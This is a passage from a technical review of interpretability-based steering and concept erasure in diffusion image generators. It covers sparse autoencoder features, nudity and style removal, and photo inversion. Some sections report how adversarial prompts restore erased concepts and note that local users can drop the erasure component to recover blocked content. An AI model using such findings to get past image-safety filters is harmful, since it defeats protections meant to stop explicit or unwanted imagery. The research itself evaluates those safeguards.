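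Four sets of prompts written to get around such protections were a harder test. On average, nudity appeared in 87.05 per cent of the original generator's pictures and 4.28 per cent of the steered ones. With TraSCE, the figure was 5.75 per cent. MACE, which changes the weights, did better at 1.68 per cent, but its pictures matched ordinary prompts less well.

Steering increased the time per picture from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds, compared with 15.62 seconds for TraSCE. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67, a slight loss of quality. When 22 people compared harmless pictures made with and without the nudity setting, they chose the steered picture 44.7 per cent of the time and the original 44.9 per cent.

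### Sparing the features that other concepts need

A phrase's strongest features may also matter for content the user wants to keep. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "nudity" and "person", which both involve the human body. Their method, Interpret then Deactivate, also works on the text encoder, but is designed to find features specific to the concept being removed.

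For each concept, the program gives every feature the highest score it gets from any word in the concept, then lists the top features. It does this for the target and for a "retain set" of concepts to preserve, then removes from the target's list every feature that also appears on a retained concept's list. Suppose the target is "purple flowers" and its features are flower, petal and purple. If the retain set includes purple curtains, the purple feature comes off the list. If it also includes yellow flowers, flower and petal come off too, and nothing remains to switch off. The rule therefore suits a distinctive target, such as a person's name, better than a combination of common parts.

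The program multiplies the scores of the remaining features by zero or a negative number and decodes the result. It also compares the decoded embedding with the original and uses the size of the difference to judge whether the prompt contains a target. If it finds no target, it passes the original embedding to the generator, so the image is unchanged.

Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities at once. A recognition program identified none of them in the new pictures, and it still identified 100 other celebrities 89.12 per cent of the time, the same as before. Those 100 were in the retain set, so 10,000 captions from real users are a fairer test of unintended changes to other pictures. The FID on these captions was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for the best of six other methods. This low score must be largely due to the check, which classed more than 95 per cent of the captions as normal when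 the negative multiplier was strong enough.

For nudity, a detector counted 18 exposed body parts in pictures from the 4,703 prompts, down from 743 with the original generator. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, up from seven.

### Switching features off in the image activations

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) intervened while the image was being generated. They trained one autoencoder on a block that affects objects and another on a block that affects style, using activations from all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To choose features, they compared each feature's share of the total activation with and without the concept, much as RIEBench does, but over many prompts and separately for each step. This selected an average of about two features per object.

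When a selected feature is more active than usual at some position, the program changes its activation from a to

γ × μ × a

where μ is the feature's average activation on the concept and γ is a negative number. If a is 3, μ is 2 and γ is −1, the new value is −6. Setting the feature to zero would only remove its contribution, whereas −6 pushes the picture away from the concept.

Cywiński and Deja tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects in 50 styles. After they removed a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8 per cent of the pictures generated from prompts that named it. The classifier still recognised other styles in 98.7 per cent of cases and objects in 98.1 per cent.

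Objects were harder to remove. Two later evaluations also include figures for SAeUron on objects: *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) and *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026).

| Figures from | Target object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
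|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |

Versions that removed more of the target also did more damage to everything else. Different strength settings could explain this pattern, but none of the three papers tests this. A removal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the retention rates.

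### Removing one combination

Removing purple flowers while keeping yellow flowers and purple curtains requires more precision than removing all flowers. Kim and colleagues tested a similar task, removing one object in one style, such as dogs in cartoon style. SAeUron removed the target in 63.0 per cent of cases but scored only 17.0 per cent for style consistency, one of the benchmark's measures of how well related pictures are preserved. In one example, targeting dogs in cartoon style also degraded flowers in that style.

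Kim and colleagues attribute this to features that several concepts share. They used labelled examples to train a new autoencoder to give similar patterns to pictures of the same combination and different patterns to the rest. It removed 94.1 per cent of targets and scored 93.5 per cent for style consistency. However, someone has to supply the labels.

Removing several concepts in turn also reveals shared features. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles with little effect on other content, but when Kim and colleagues removed five objects one after another, SAeUron became much worse at preserving the rest.

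### Damage that a classifier misses

Removing content should be easier to check than adding it, because researchers can run a detector on thousands of pictures and count how many still contain the object. When they add flowers, they have to judge whether the flowers are in the right place and fit the scene. But the detector's count doesn't separate clean removals from ruined pictures, since an edit that turns a picture of a horse into a grey blob also counts as a removal.

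Cassano and colleagues asked an AI model to look for such faults, and it found them in 2 per cent of Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures and 57 per cent of those from which SAeUron had removed an object. *SAEmnesia* (2025), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, uses labels to tie each concept to one feature. It averaged 91.5 per cent across the benchmark's three measures for objects, but the AI model found faults in 49.8 per cent of its pictures. On a smaller sample, the majority of 18 human raters found faults in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's pictures and in none of the originals, so the AI model's counts were probably too low.

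The likely cause is the large negative multipliers. At SAeUron's median setting, 27.6 per cent of the activation values fell outside the range seen in normal generation. Cywiński and Deja say they add back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron leaves this step out, which could make the pictures worse. The omission can't be the whole explanation, because Cassano and colleagues found faults in 61 per cent of pictures when they subtracted Surkov and colleagues' features directly from SDXL Turbo's activations. That method removed the target in only 13.9 per cent of cases.

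Their remedy uses the features only to find the object. Wherever those features are active, and at neighbouring positions, the program replaces the activations with those from random positions elsewhere in the same picture. On the lawn, it might overwrite the flower patches with grass. With SAeUron's autoencoder, this reduced the share of faulty pictures from 57 to 16.3 per cent and removed almost as many objects (85.4 per cent). Styles were preserved more often, but other objects slightly less often (81.1 per cent). Some targets barely benefited. For dogs, faulty pictures fell only from 56.9 to 52.9 per cent.

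### Acting on the words or on the picture

Tian and colleagues chose the text encoder because the image network runs at every denoising step, so even a small change there can have unexpected effects. A change in the text encoder happens once, before the first step. *Concept Steerers* adds that many generators share the same few text encoders, so one autoencoder can serve several of them. Changing the image activations is only slightly slower. Cywiński and Deja put the extra time at 10 per cent, and Kim and colleagues measured about 2 per cent.

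Image activations have the advantage of showing where the concept is appearing. A prompt for "a meadow in June" might produce flowers without mentioning them. A check on the text could miss them, but a flower feature in the image network could detect them as they form and limit the change to those positions.

The nudity test gives some idea of how much this matters, since its prompts don't explicitly ask for nudity. Cassano and colleagues report a total of 18 detections for SAeUron, the same as Interpret then Deactivate's total. For this concept at least, the text encoder seems to pick up enough of what a prompt implies. The choice matters more when the user wants to clear only one part of the picture, which a change to the text can't do.

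### Whether the concept can come back

A detector can show only that a concept is missing from the pictures tested, and another prompt might still produce it. The concept may also survive in features or positions that the program did not change. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the positions where SAeUron's features were active, the removal rate was 49.1 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent when the neighbouring positions were replaced too. Enough information about the object had spread to those neighbours for the later layers to generate it anyway.

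Hostile prompts can also bring removed concepts back. Tian and colleagues found that such prompts succeeded in 12.6 per cent of attempts against Interpret then Deactivate and 21.1 per cent against the next best method. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron lost very little of its effect under attack, but in Cassano and colleagues' tests on objects, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent.

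Methods that change the weights don't necessarily delete the concept either. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six of them by adding feature directions from the original generator to the edited one. A detector found the concept again in 40 of 67 combinations of method and concept, mostly objects and nudity. In some of these cases, the picture contained only a texture, such as cat fur without a cat. The added directions can also produce the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the concept may come from them rather than from anything left in the edited generator.

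SAeUron, Concept Steerers and Interpret then Deactivate leave everything the generator learned in place, so anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can leave out the autoencoder and get the removed content back.

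## 2026: choosing a feature from a typed phrase

By 2025, researchers could switch sparse autoencoder features on and off inside a diffusion model. But to find the right feature, they had to explore a dictionary by hand, as on the website of Surkov and colleagues, or first generate a picture that already showed the change, as in RIEBench. *Concept Steerers* accepted a typed phrase, but it acted on the prompt, so it affected the whole picture.

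Xu and colleagues published D-Scope in September 2026. It uses a phrase to choose a feature of the image activations, and a mask can confine the change to one area. D-Scope doesn't need a second picture or written descriptions like those MILAN produced.

### Building the index

The preparation happens once for each dictionary. Xu and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures from ordinary captions and run the autoencoder on the activations at every position. For each feature, they find the position in each picture where the feature is most active, cut out a square patch four grid cells wide around it, and keep the 64 patches with the highest activations. Each picture can supply only one patch per feature, so the 64 patches come from 64 different pictures.

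SigLIP 2 turns each patch into a vector, which they scale to length 1. They multiply each vector by the feature's activation on that patch, add up the results and scale the sum to length 1:

v = (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a₆₄e₆₄) ÷ (length of the sum)

Here e is a patch's vector, a is the activation, and v is the feature's centroid, its average position in the SigLIP 2 space. With two patches, (1, 0) at activation 3 and (0, 1) at activation 1, the weighted sum is (3, 1), and scaling it to length 1 gives a centroid of about (0.95, 0.32).

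Xu and colleagues mention an earlier method, SemanticLens (2025), that searches a network's parts by averaging the embeddings of their most active image regions. They add a link from each centroid to a decoder direction in a diffusion model, so the search also returns a direction that can be used for steering.

A feature enters the index only if it is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 pictures. This rule avoids averages based on a handful of examples, but it can exclude features for rare things. A feature that responds only to purple flowers would be excluded if fewer than 64 of the pictures contained purple flowers, even if switching it on would produce them perfectly.

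A centroid can also fail to show that a feature responds to more than one thing. If a feature is active on both purple flowers and wooden fences, its centroid lies somewhere between the two. The user can check for this by looking at the 64 patches.

### Direct and contrastive matching

The simplest search, direct matching, picks the feature whose centroid is closest to the whole phrase, which can favour either the object or the colour.

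Contrastive matching subtracts a second phrase, the reference, before searching. If t stands for a phrase's vector, scaled to length 1, the two searches use these vectors:

direct: r = t(phrase)

contrastive: r = (t(phrase) − t(reference)) ÷ (length of the difference)

In both cases, the program chooses the feature with the largest r · v.

For a toy version, let the first number measure how much something is a flower and the second how purple it is. "Purple flowers" is (0.8, 0.6) and "flowers" is (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.2, 0.6), which becomes about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for flowers and one for purple things:

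| Feature | Centroid | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| Purple | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Direct matching picks the flower feature, and contrastive matching picks the purple one.

On a bare lawn, the user needs the flower feature, since forcing on the purple feature would probably just turn the grass purple. The flowers might come out in any colour, so making them purple could take a second edit. In a bed of white flowers, the purple feature is the better choice because the flowers are already there.

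Contrastive matching can miss a feature that fits the phrase exactly. If the dictionary also had a purple-flower feature with the centroid (0.8, 0.6), direct matching would give it the maximum score of 1. Contrastive matching would give it only 0.32 and still choose the purple feature, whose patches might show curtains and grapes.

When the prompt already specifies a competing attribute, Xu and colleagues include that attribute in the reference. For the white flowers, the reference would be "white flowers". Adding a third number for whiteness makes the phrase (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the reference (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their difference, after scaling, is about (0, 0.71, −0.71). The flower part cancels, and the search now favours purple features and avoids white ones.

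StyleCLIP also subtracted a neutral phrase, but it compared the result with the changes each channel caused in test pictures. D-Scope instead compares it with pictures in which the feature happened to be active.

### Applying the feature

To test the chosen feature, the program generates the picture again and, at every denoising step, changes the activations h at each position to

h′ = h + M × ρ × R × u

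M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. The vector u is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and ρ is the steering strength. R is the typical length of an activation vector at that step, which Xu and colleagues measure on 200 unedited pictures. If R is 40 and ρ is 0.15, the program adds a vector of length 6.

The mask comes from SAM 3, a segmentation program that outlines the object in the unedited picture.

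Increasing the strength, ρ, doesn't always help. In one example, Xu and colleagues searched for "red dress" with "dress" as the reference and applied the resulting feature to a picture of a dress. Raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't bring the dress any closer to the phrase, but it nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

The search can only return features that are in the index, so Xu and colleagues first examined which type of autoencoder produces the best features for it. They trained 150 autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 18,432 features, covering two generators, five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations. The three types were TopK, L1 penalty and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to zero.

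Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activations. One of the 150, a TopK autoencoder trained on an early layer of a generator called Nitro-1-PixArt, had an explained variance of 0.9997, where 1 is perfect. But only 1.5 per cent of its features, fewer than 300, were active during the last 256,000 training examples. In a random sample of 184 features, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures.

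The definition of explained variance may account for part of this:

explained variance = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the activations)

Xu and colleagues calculate both variances across all channels and positions together, so fixed differences between channels count as variance even though they are the same in every picture. For example, if a layer has two channels whose activations are (101, 1) at one position and (99, −1) at another, the variance of the four numbers is 2,501, nearly all of it because the first channel is always near 100 and the second always near 0. An autoencoder that always returned (100, 0) would capture no difference between the two positions. Its errors would still have a variance of only 1, giving an explained variance of 1 − 1/2,501, or 0.9996.

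Centring is a simple precaution that starts the autoencoder's constants at the average activation, so that the features don't have to reproduce it. It increased the share of active features in every matched comparison. But in the Nitro layer, the share rose only to 7.4 per cent, and the number of sampled features with enough examples stayed at one.

Layer depth had a large effect. In all 30 matched pairs, reconstruction was worse and the share of active features was higher in the latest layer tested than in the earliest. In the latest Nitro layer, the same type of autoencoder had an explained variance of only 0.943 but used 56.3 per cent of its features.

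For steering, Xu and colleagues used the 30 dictionaries from a middle layer, whose indexes ranged from 373 to 18,298 features. For each generator, the three smallest indexes gave the weakest edits. With L1 and JumpReLU, centring made the index 1.8 to 4.4 times as large and improved the average edit in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Beyond a certain index size, more features didn't reliably help. TopK already had more than 12,000 indexed features without centring or rescaling, and centring brought no consistent gain. On Nitro, excluding the three smallest indexes, larger indexes tended to go with weaker edits. Xu and colleagues trained each autoencoder only once. Some of the differences between dictionaries may be due to chance, since earlier work they cite shows that two runs on the same data can learn different features.

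### A thousand edits

The benchmark has 100 target descriptions, each with ten prompts. Five don't specify the target attribute, and five specify a conflicting one. For the target "rose in full bloom", one prompt describes a single rose in a garden and another a closed rosebud in the same garden. In other cases, the goal is to turn a green dress red, a wooden chair into a metal one, or a closed umbrella into an open one.

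Xu and colleagues measure the gain with SigLIP 2. They crop the picture around the object before and after the edit, score each crop's similarity to the phrase, and subtract the first score from the second. If the similarity rises from 0.100 to 0.131, the gain is 0.031. They measure damage with LPIPS, applied only outside the mask.

They compared the features with two alternatives that use more information. One rewrites the prompt to include the change and generates a new picture from the same noise. The other subtracts the original picture's average activation inside the mask from the new picture's and uses the difference as a dense direction.

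The tests used SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which generate a picture in one step, and SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives. The table gives results in thousandths, with the rows for features averaged over 15 dictionaries:

| | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro: gain | Nitro: outside change | SANA: gain | SANA: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
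| Direct matching | 21.8 | 161 | 17.9 | 58 | 19.8 | 222 |
| Contrastive matching | 30.6 | 160 | 19.9 | 52 | 28.4 | 239 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |

Contrastive matching had a higher gain than direct matching in all 45 comparisons, with every dictionary and generator. The improvement was 40 per cent on SANA-Sprint and 44 per cent on SANA, but only 11 per cent on Nitro.

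The best dictionaries reached 86 per cent of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78 per cent on Nitro. That is a good result for a single feature chosen from a few words, because the dense direction needs a picture that already shows the change.

Contrastive matching protected the surroundings less consistently. Compared with direct matching, it reduced the change in the surroundings for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro and 8 of the 15 on SANA-Sprint, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects features only by what activates them, while side effects depend on how a feature's decoder direction affects the later layers.

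The dense direction's results also weaken one argument for using dictionaries, that a single sparse feature should make a cleaner edit than a direction that includes every difference between two pictures. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, contrastive matching with every dictionary gave a smaller gain and a larger outside change than the dense direction. The features disturbed the surroundings less only on Nitro, where they also achieved much less of the requested change.

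Steering with features compares well with rewriting the prompt. On SANA-Sprint, features chosen by contrastive matching achieved about 80 per cent of the gain that rewriting did, with about 40 per cent as much change outside the target.

Edits on SANA still worked with the dictionaries and chosen features from SANA-Sprint, which avoids training a second set. However, changes outside the edited area were about 50% larger than on SANA-Sprint.

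### How far to trust the gains

For every edit, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, and kept the picture with the highest gain. They therefore used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result. A change that SigLIP 2 scores highly but that doesn't look right to a person would do well at all three stages, and there are no human ratings of the edits to reveal such changes.

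Taking the best of ten attempts also raises the score even when the feature is useless. If such a feature moved the similarity up or down at random, at least one of ten independent attempts would raise it in about 999 of 1,000 cases. Real attempts with one feature aren't independent, so the effect must be smaller, but a positive average gain still isn't much evidence on its own. The benchmark results don't include a randomly chosen feature tested at the same ten strengths, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from selection.

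The comparisons between methods are more reliable because direct matching, contrastive matching and the dense direction all had the same ten attempts. They show how well each method works with a well-chosen strength. A user who set one strength for all edits would get worse results.

The advantage of contrastive matching probably depends on the type of edit. In a picture that already shows a dress, forcing on a dress feature can hardly bring it closer to "red dress", while a red feature supplies what is missing. In a picture of a bare lawn, the dress itself is missing, so direct matching could well be the better method. The benchmark doesn't test this because it only alters existing objects.

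In the benchmark, colours, textures and patterns were easier to change than an object's state or shape. *Paint by Word* found a similar difference with typed words and GANs five years earlier. Opening a closed umbrella requires replacing old structure with new structure, and adding one direction equally across the whole mask seems poorly suited to that.

### Removing a style and detecting nudity

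Xu and colleagues also used single features from the same dictionaries to suppress ten artistic styles. They chose these features by comparing activations between styles, as SAeUron does, not from a typed phrase. They then picked the settings that removed the target style most often while keeping other styles and objects at least 90 per cent recognisable. With these settings, a classifier no longer recognised the target style in 53.8 per cent of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0 per cent from Nitro, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 per cent when they used another style's feature. The first two figures may be a little high because they chose the settings using the same pictures as the final scores.

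The averages conceal large differences:

| Style | Removed on SANA-Sprint | Removed on Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Pop art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Pencil drawing | 100% | 87.5% |

A concept that responds well to one feature in one generator may hardly respond in another, so a user can't assume a successful edit will carry over.

Detection was easier. Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled pictures to find the SANA-Sprint feature that best separated nude from non-nude images, then tested it on 118 new ones. The chance that a randomly chosen nude picture activated the feature more than a randomly chosen non-nude one was 0.98. The test included 40 pictures of swimwear, bare limbs and similar content that might have activated it wrongly. This shows that one feature can be an excellent detector, but the experiment never forced the feature on.

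### CASL: training a link between features and a concept

D-Scope searches the same dictionary for each phrase, whereas *CASL*, from January 2026, trains a small extra component for each concept. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the U-Net bottleneck of diffusion models that generate faces, dogs or churches.

To add a concept such as smiling, they take 1,000 real photographs and a pair of phrases, "face" and "smiling face". A table of weights, W, converts the autoencoder's feature activations into a change in the generator's activations:

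change = W × feature activations + constants

Training adjusts W so that the edit moves the picture, as measured by CLIP, in the direction from the first phrase to the second. A penalty on the difference between the original and edited pictures discourages other changes. The generator and the autoencoder stay fixed. The autoencoder takes about six hours to train on one graphics card, and each new concept then takes minutes.

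The researchers next look for the feature with the largest weights in W and steer with that feature alone. At each position, they add

α × z × w

where α is the strength, z is the feature's current activation, and w is the list of weights that W assigns to the feature. If α is 2, z is 3 and w is (0.5, −0.2), the change is (3, −1.2). They apply it during the noisier half of the denoising process.

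This differs from forcing a feature on in two ways. First, the direction w comes from the concept training and isn't the feature's decoder direction. Second, the formula multiplies by z, so nothing changes where the feature is inactive. In an image of a bare lawn, a feature that responds only to flowers would have z = 0 everywhere, so raising the strength would not produce a flower.

So it is uncertain whether the chosen feature represents smiling. It might respond to mouths in general, with w supplying the smile. A test in *CASL* is consistent with this interpretation. A classifier given only the top feature for smiling distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the top 16 features, accuracy rose to 99.3 per cent. The dictionary does contain the information about smiling, but most of it is spread over several features.

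Even so, steering with one feature was more precise than steering with several. The researchers measured precision with a ratio:

precision = average change in the target attribute ÷ average change in all other attributes

Classifiers trained on face photographs score each attribute. If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, its precision is 4. With one feature, precision stayed nearly constant as the strength increased, because wanted and unwanted changes grew together. With more features, precision fell. Precision ignores the direction of the change, so removing a smile would count as much as adding one.

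With the main classifier, ResNet18, the new method beat five editing methods on all five facial attributes tested. This ranking doesn't hold with other classifiers, as the results for smiling show:

| Classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit | Kwon and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 | 3.49 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 4.68 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

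SwiftEdit, a fast text-based editor, comes first with three of the four classifiers. Each figure is an average over 32 pictures whose individual scores varied widely. In another case, with VGG16 and the attribute "big nose", a picture the generator had reconstructed without editing scored 0.907, and the CASL edit scored 0.902. *CASL* itself warns that the ratio is very sensitive to the choice of classifier.

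The evidence for better precision is weak. The researchers describe the steering as a way to test what features mean, not as an editing tool, and it has no mask to let users choose a location.

### The Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle

In November 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues published the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, a language model they trained to answer questions about Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations. It uses no dictionary, and the user describes the desired change as a set of questions and answers.

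The oracle consists of a small network and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The network condenses the activations at 1,024 image positions into 64 vectors. These replace 64 dummy words in Llama's input, and the user's question follows them. Yamamoto and colleagues trained both parts on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures.

After six of the 28 denoising steps, the oracle correctly answered 66.6 per cent of questions about details that the prompt hadn't specified. An ordinary image-reading model, given the generator's blurred estimate of the picture at the same step, answered 43.5 per cent correctly. Without any activations, the oracle got 35.9 per cent right by guessing from the question, so the activations don't account for all of its 66.6 per cent.

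To steer towards a pencil sketch, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote three questions, such as "What medium is the image made in?", each with a desired answer ("Pencil") and an undesired one ("Photography"). The oracle assigns each answer a log-likelihood, ℓ, which is higher when the answer seems more probable. Training minimises

log(1 + exp(ℓ_undesired − ℓ_desired))

averaged over the questions. If the undesired answer has −0.5 and the desired one −2, the loss is about 1.70. If training brings them to −2.3 and −0.3, it falls to about 0.13. A second term keeps the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were.

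This method requires retraining, which adjusts the attribute's LoRA adapter and takes about 18 minutes per adapter on one graphics card. Training the oracle takes about nine days, and Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate one for each of the three denoising steps they studied.

They compared the results with Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter from a pair of phrases describing the presence and absence of an attribute. They also repeated their own training with the image-reading model in place of the oracle. The eight attributes were watercolour, ink drawing, anime, pencil sketch, sepia, minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. An AI judge decided whether each picture showed the attribute.

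Since a stronger edit succeeds more often but also changes more of the picture, they set limits on DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look. The table gives the share of successful edits, averaged over the attributes:

| Limit on image change | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Image-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.406 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 0.4 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.312 |

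At the tightest limit, the oracle succeeded more than twice as often as either alternative and had the best result for seven of the eight attributes, all except minimal composition. The oracle's lead over the image-reading model, which was trained the same way, suggests that reading the activations directly helps.

The lead over Concept Sliders is harder to judge. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for the oracle's adapters but only four for Concept Sliders (1, 2, 4 and 8). For watercolour, Concept Sliders succeeded in 19 per cent of pictures at the 0.3 limit and in all of them at 0.4. An intermediate strength might have done much better within the 0.3 limit. The researchers also used only 32 prompts per attribute, and they used the same prompts to choose the strength and to report the result.

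All eight attributes affect the whole picture, and the adapter has no mask. For rain, the attribute closest to adding something new, the oracle succeeded in 59 per cent of pictures at the tightest limit, compared with 34 per cent for Concept Sliders. For the bed of white flowers, a user could ask what colour the flowers are, with "purple" as the desired answer and "white" as the undesired one. The adapter would then push every flower in the picture towards purple.

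In a smaller experiment on the colour of one object, Yamamoto and colleagues attached an adapter only to the eight parts of the generator that the oracle had ranked highest for door colour. They trained it to make doors blue, and the judge then found a blue door in 33.0 per cent of the pictures. The figure was 24.5 per cent with adapters on eight parts selected for a different attribute, and 9.5 per cent with adapters on eight random parts. The parts ranked highest for door colour were better places to intervene than the others, but about two-thirds of the pictures still had no blue door.

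## Editing a real photograph

Nearly all the edits described so far changed pictures that the generator had made, so the researcher could run it again from the same random input and force a flower unit on partway through. A photograph of a lawn has no such input and no activations, because a camera made it. Before anyone can force a unit on, a program has to find an input from which the generator reproduces the photo, a step called inversion.

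A useful inversion must closely match the photo, including its particular fence and tree, while using activations like those the generator normally produces. The later layers learned how to use a flower unit only in combination with such activations. These requirements conflict. A program with enough freedom can match almost any photo by pushing activations to unusual values, but edits then tend to go wrong. If it keeps to ordinary values, edits work better, but the copy may be less accurate, for example showing a hedge instead of the fence.

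### Fitting a GAN to one photo

*Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes GAN Paint's successor, which accepts uploaded photos. An encoder network first estimates the activations on the generator's 8-by-8 grid. The program then adjusts this estimate to bring the generator's output closer to the photo, comparing the two images by their pixel colours and by the responses of a recognition network.

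This recovered the activations almost perfectly for pictures the generator had made. For real photos, it recovered the layout but lost much of the detail. A generator trained on churches left out people and vehicles, which suggests it couldn't generate them.

Bau and colleagues therefore fit the generator to each photo after the user's edit. The early layers, which settle what objects are present and where, stay exactly as they were. In the later layers, the program multiplies each activation by 1 + δ and chooses the corrections δ to minimise

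difference from the photo outside the mask + 0.1 × (sum of δ²)

If an activation is 4 and reproducing the brickwork in the photo requires 5, δ is 0.25. The second term keeps the corrections small. A small extra network learns new corrections for each edit in just under 30 seconds, while the generator's weights stay fixed. When the researchers changed those weights directly, the generator became oversensitive to small changes in its activations and produced artifacts. They used direct weight changes only for quick previews.

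The edit works as in GAN Paint, with an added strength setting, s. The program replaces the chosen units' activations with s times their average for the object, so s = 0 removes the object and a larger s makes it more pronounced. The user can set the strength to low, medium or high.

The measure of preservation was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures' pixels differ less. Copies of unedited photos averaged 30.6, or a typical error of about 7.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Stopping after a tenth of the fitting steps gave 24.6, or an error of about 15.

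They also asked 206 people which of two edited photos looked more realistic. Most of the alternatives took the new object from the generator's output and merged it into the photo by a conventional method. Each row rests on 1,200 comparisons:

| Alternative | Preferred to the fitted generator |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Generator with changed weights | 33.1% |
| Generator without fitting | 37.4% |
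| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |

Fitting clearly improved on the plain generator. Its lead over Laplacian blending is too small to mean much, since the comparisons covered only 20 edited photos. The study measured how well a new object blended in, but not how often forcing the units produced one. In one failure, switching off the chair units left distorted shapes like chair legs. The fitted church generator could preserve a parked car already in a photo, but it couldn't add one.

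### Using matched units as a guide

*Rosetta Neurons* compares units as well as making the usual comparison between pictures. The method looks for pairs of units, one in a GAN and one in a recognition network such as CLIP, that are active in the same places across 1,600 generated pictures. It keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. This typically yields about 50 concepts, such as noses, outlines and the colour red, without any labelling in advance.

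A recognition network can process a photo directly, so its activations show how active the matching units in the generator should be at each position. The program searches for a generator input that produces similar activations. This search alone gives a very loose copy of the photo. For example, given a photo of a dog and a GAN that draws only cats, it produces a cat in the dog's pose.

Combining the matched units with a standard comparison of the two pictures produced a closer copy. On 5,000 photos of varied subjects, this raised the PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42, which reduces the typical error from about 51 to 43 out of 255. At that level of error, the copy is still visibly different from the original photo.

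To edit, the user alters the activation maps and repeats the search. Lowering one or two maps emptied a glass of beer and cleared the food from a plate. Raising others added foam to an espresso and a tongue to a dog. The generator's weights stay fixed in these edits. The paper presents them as examples and doesn't report a success rate. Its high-resolution edit of a real photo first used pivotal tuning, which adjusts the generator's weights to fit the photo. Both this paper and Bau and colleagues got more faithful copies by adapting the generator as well as its input.

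The method failed on diffusion models. The researchers guessed that each denoising step depends more on the noisy picture it receives than on any particular unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since shown matching units in diffusion transformers and CLIP, so the 2023 failure doesn't mean that such units don't exist.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

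A diffusion model turns noise into a picture, so inverting it means finding the noise that would have become the photo. The standard method, DDIM inversion, runs a deterministic version of the denoising process in reverse. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program uses that estimate to add noise instead of removing it.

Reversing a denoising step exactly requires the network's estimate for the noisier picture, which the program hasn't computed yet, so it uses the estimate for the current picture instead. As a simplified example, suppose each denoising step removes a tenth of a number, so that 10 becomes 9. To undo this exactly, the program would have to add a tenth of 10. It only has the 9, so it adds 0.9 and gets 9.9. Denoising 9.9 gives 8.91, an error of 1 per cent. After 20 steps of adding noise and 20 of removing it, the 9 has become about 7.4.

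*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) notes that later steps can amplify a small error in the starting noise until it is visible. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) shows copies with the wrong train windows, fruit shapes and table structure. It also finds that models with few denoising steps, such as SDXL Turbo, damage the background more. This is a drawback for steering, because Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, and Xu and colleagues trained theirs on one-step generators.

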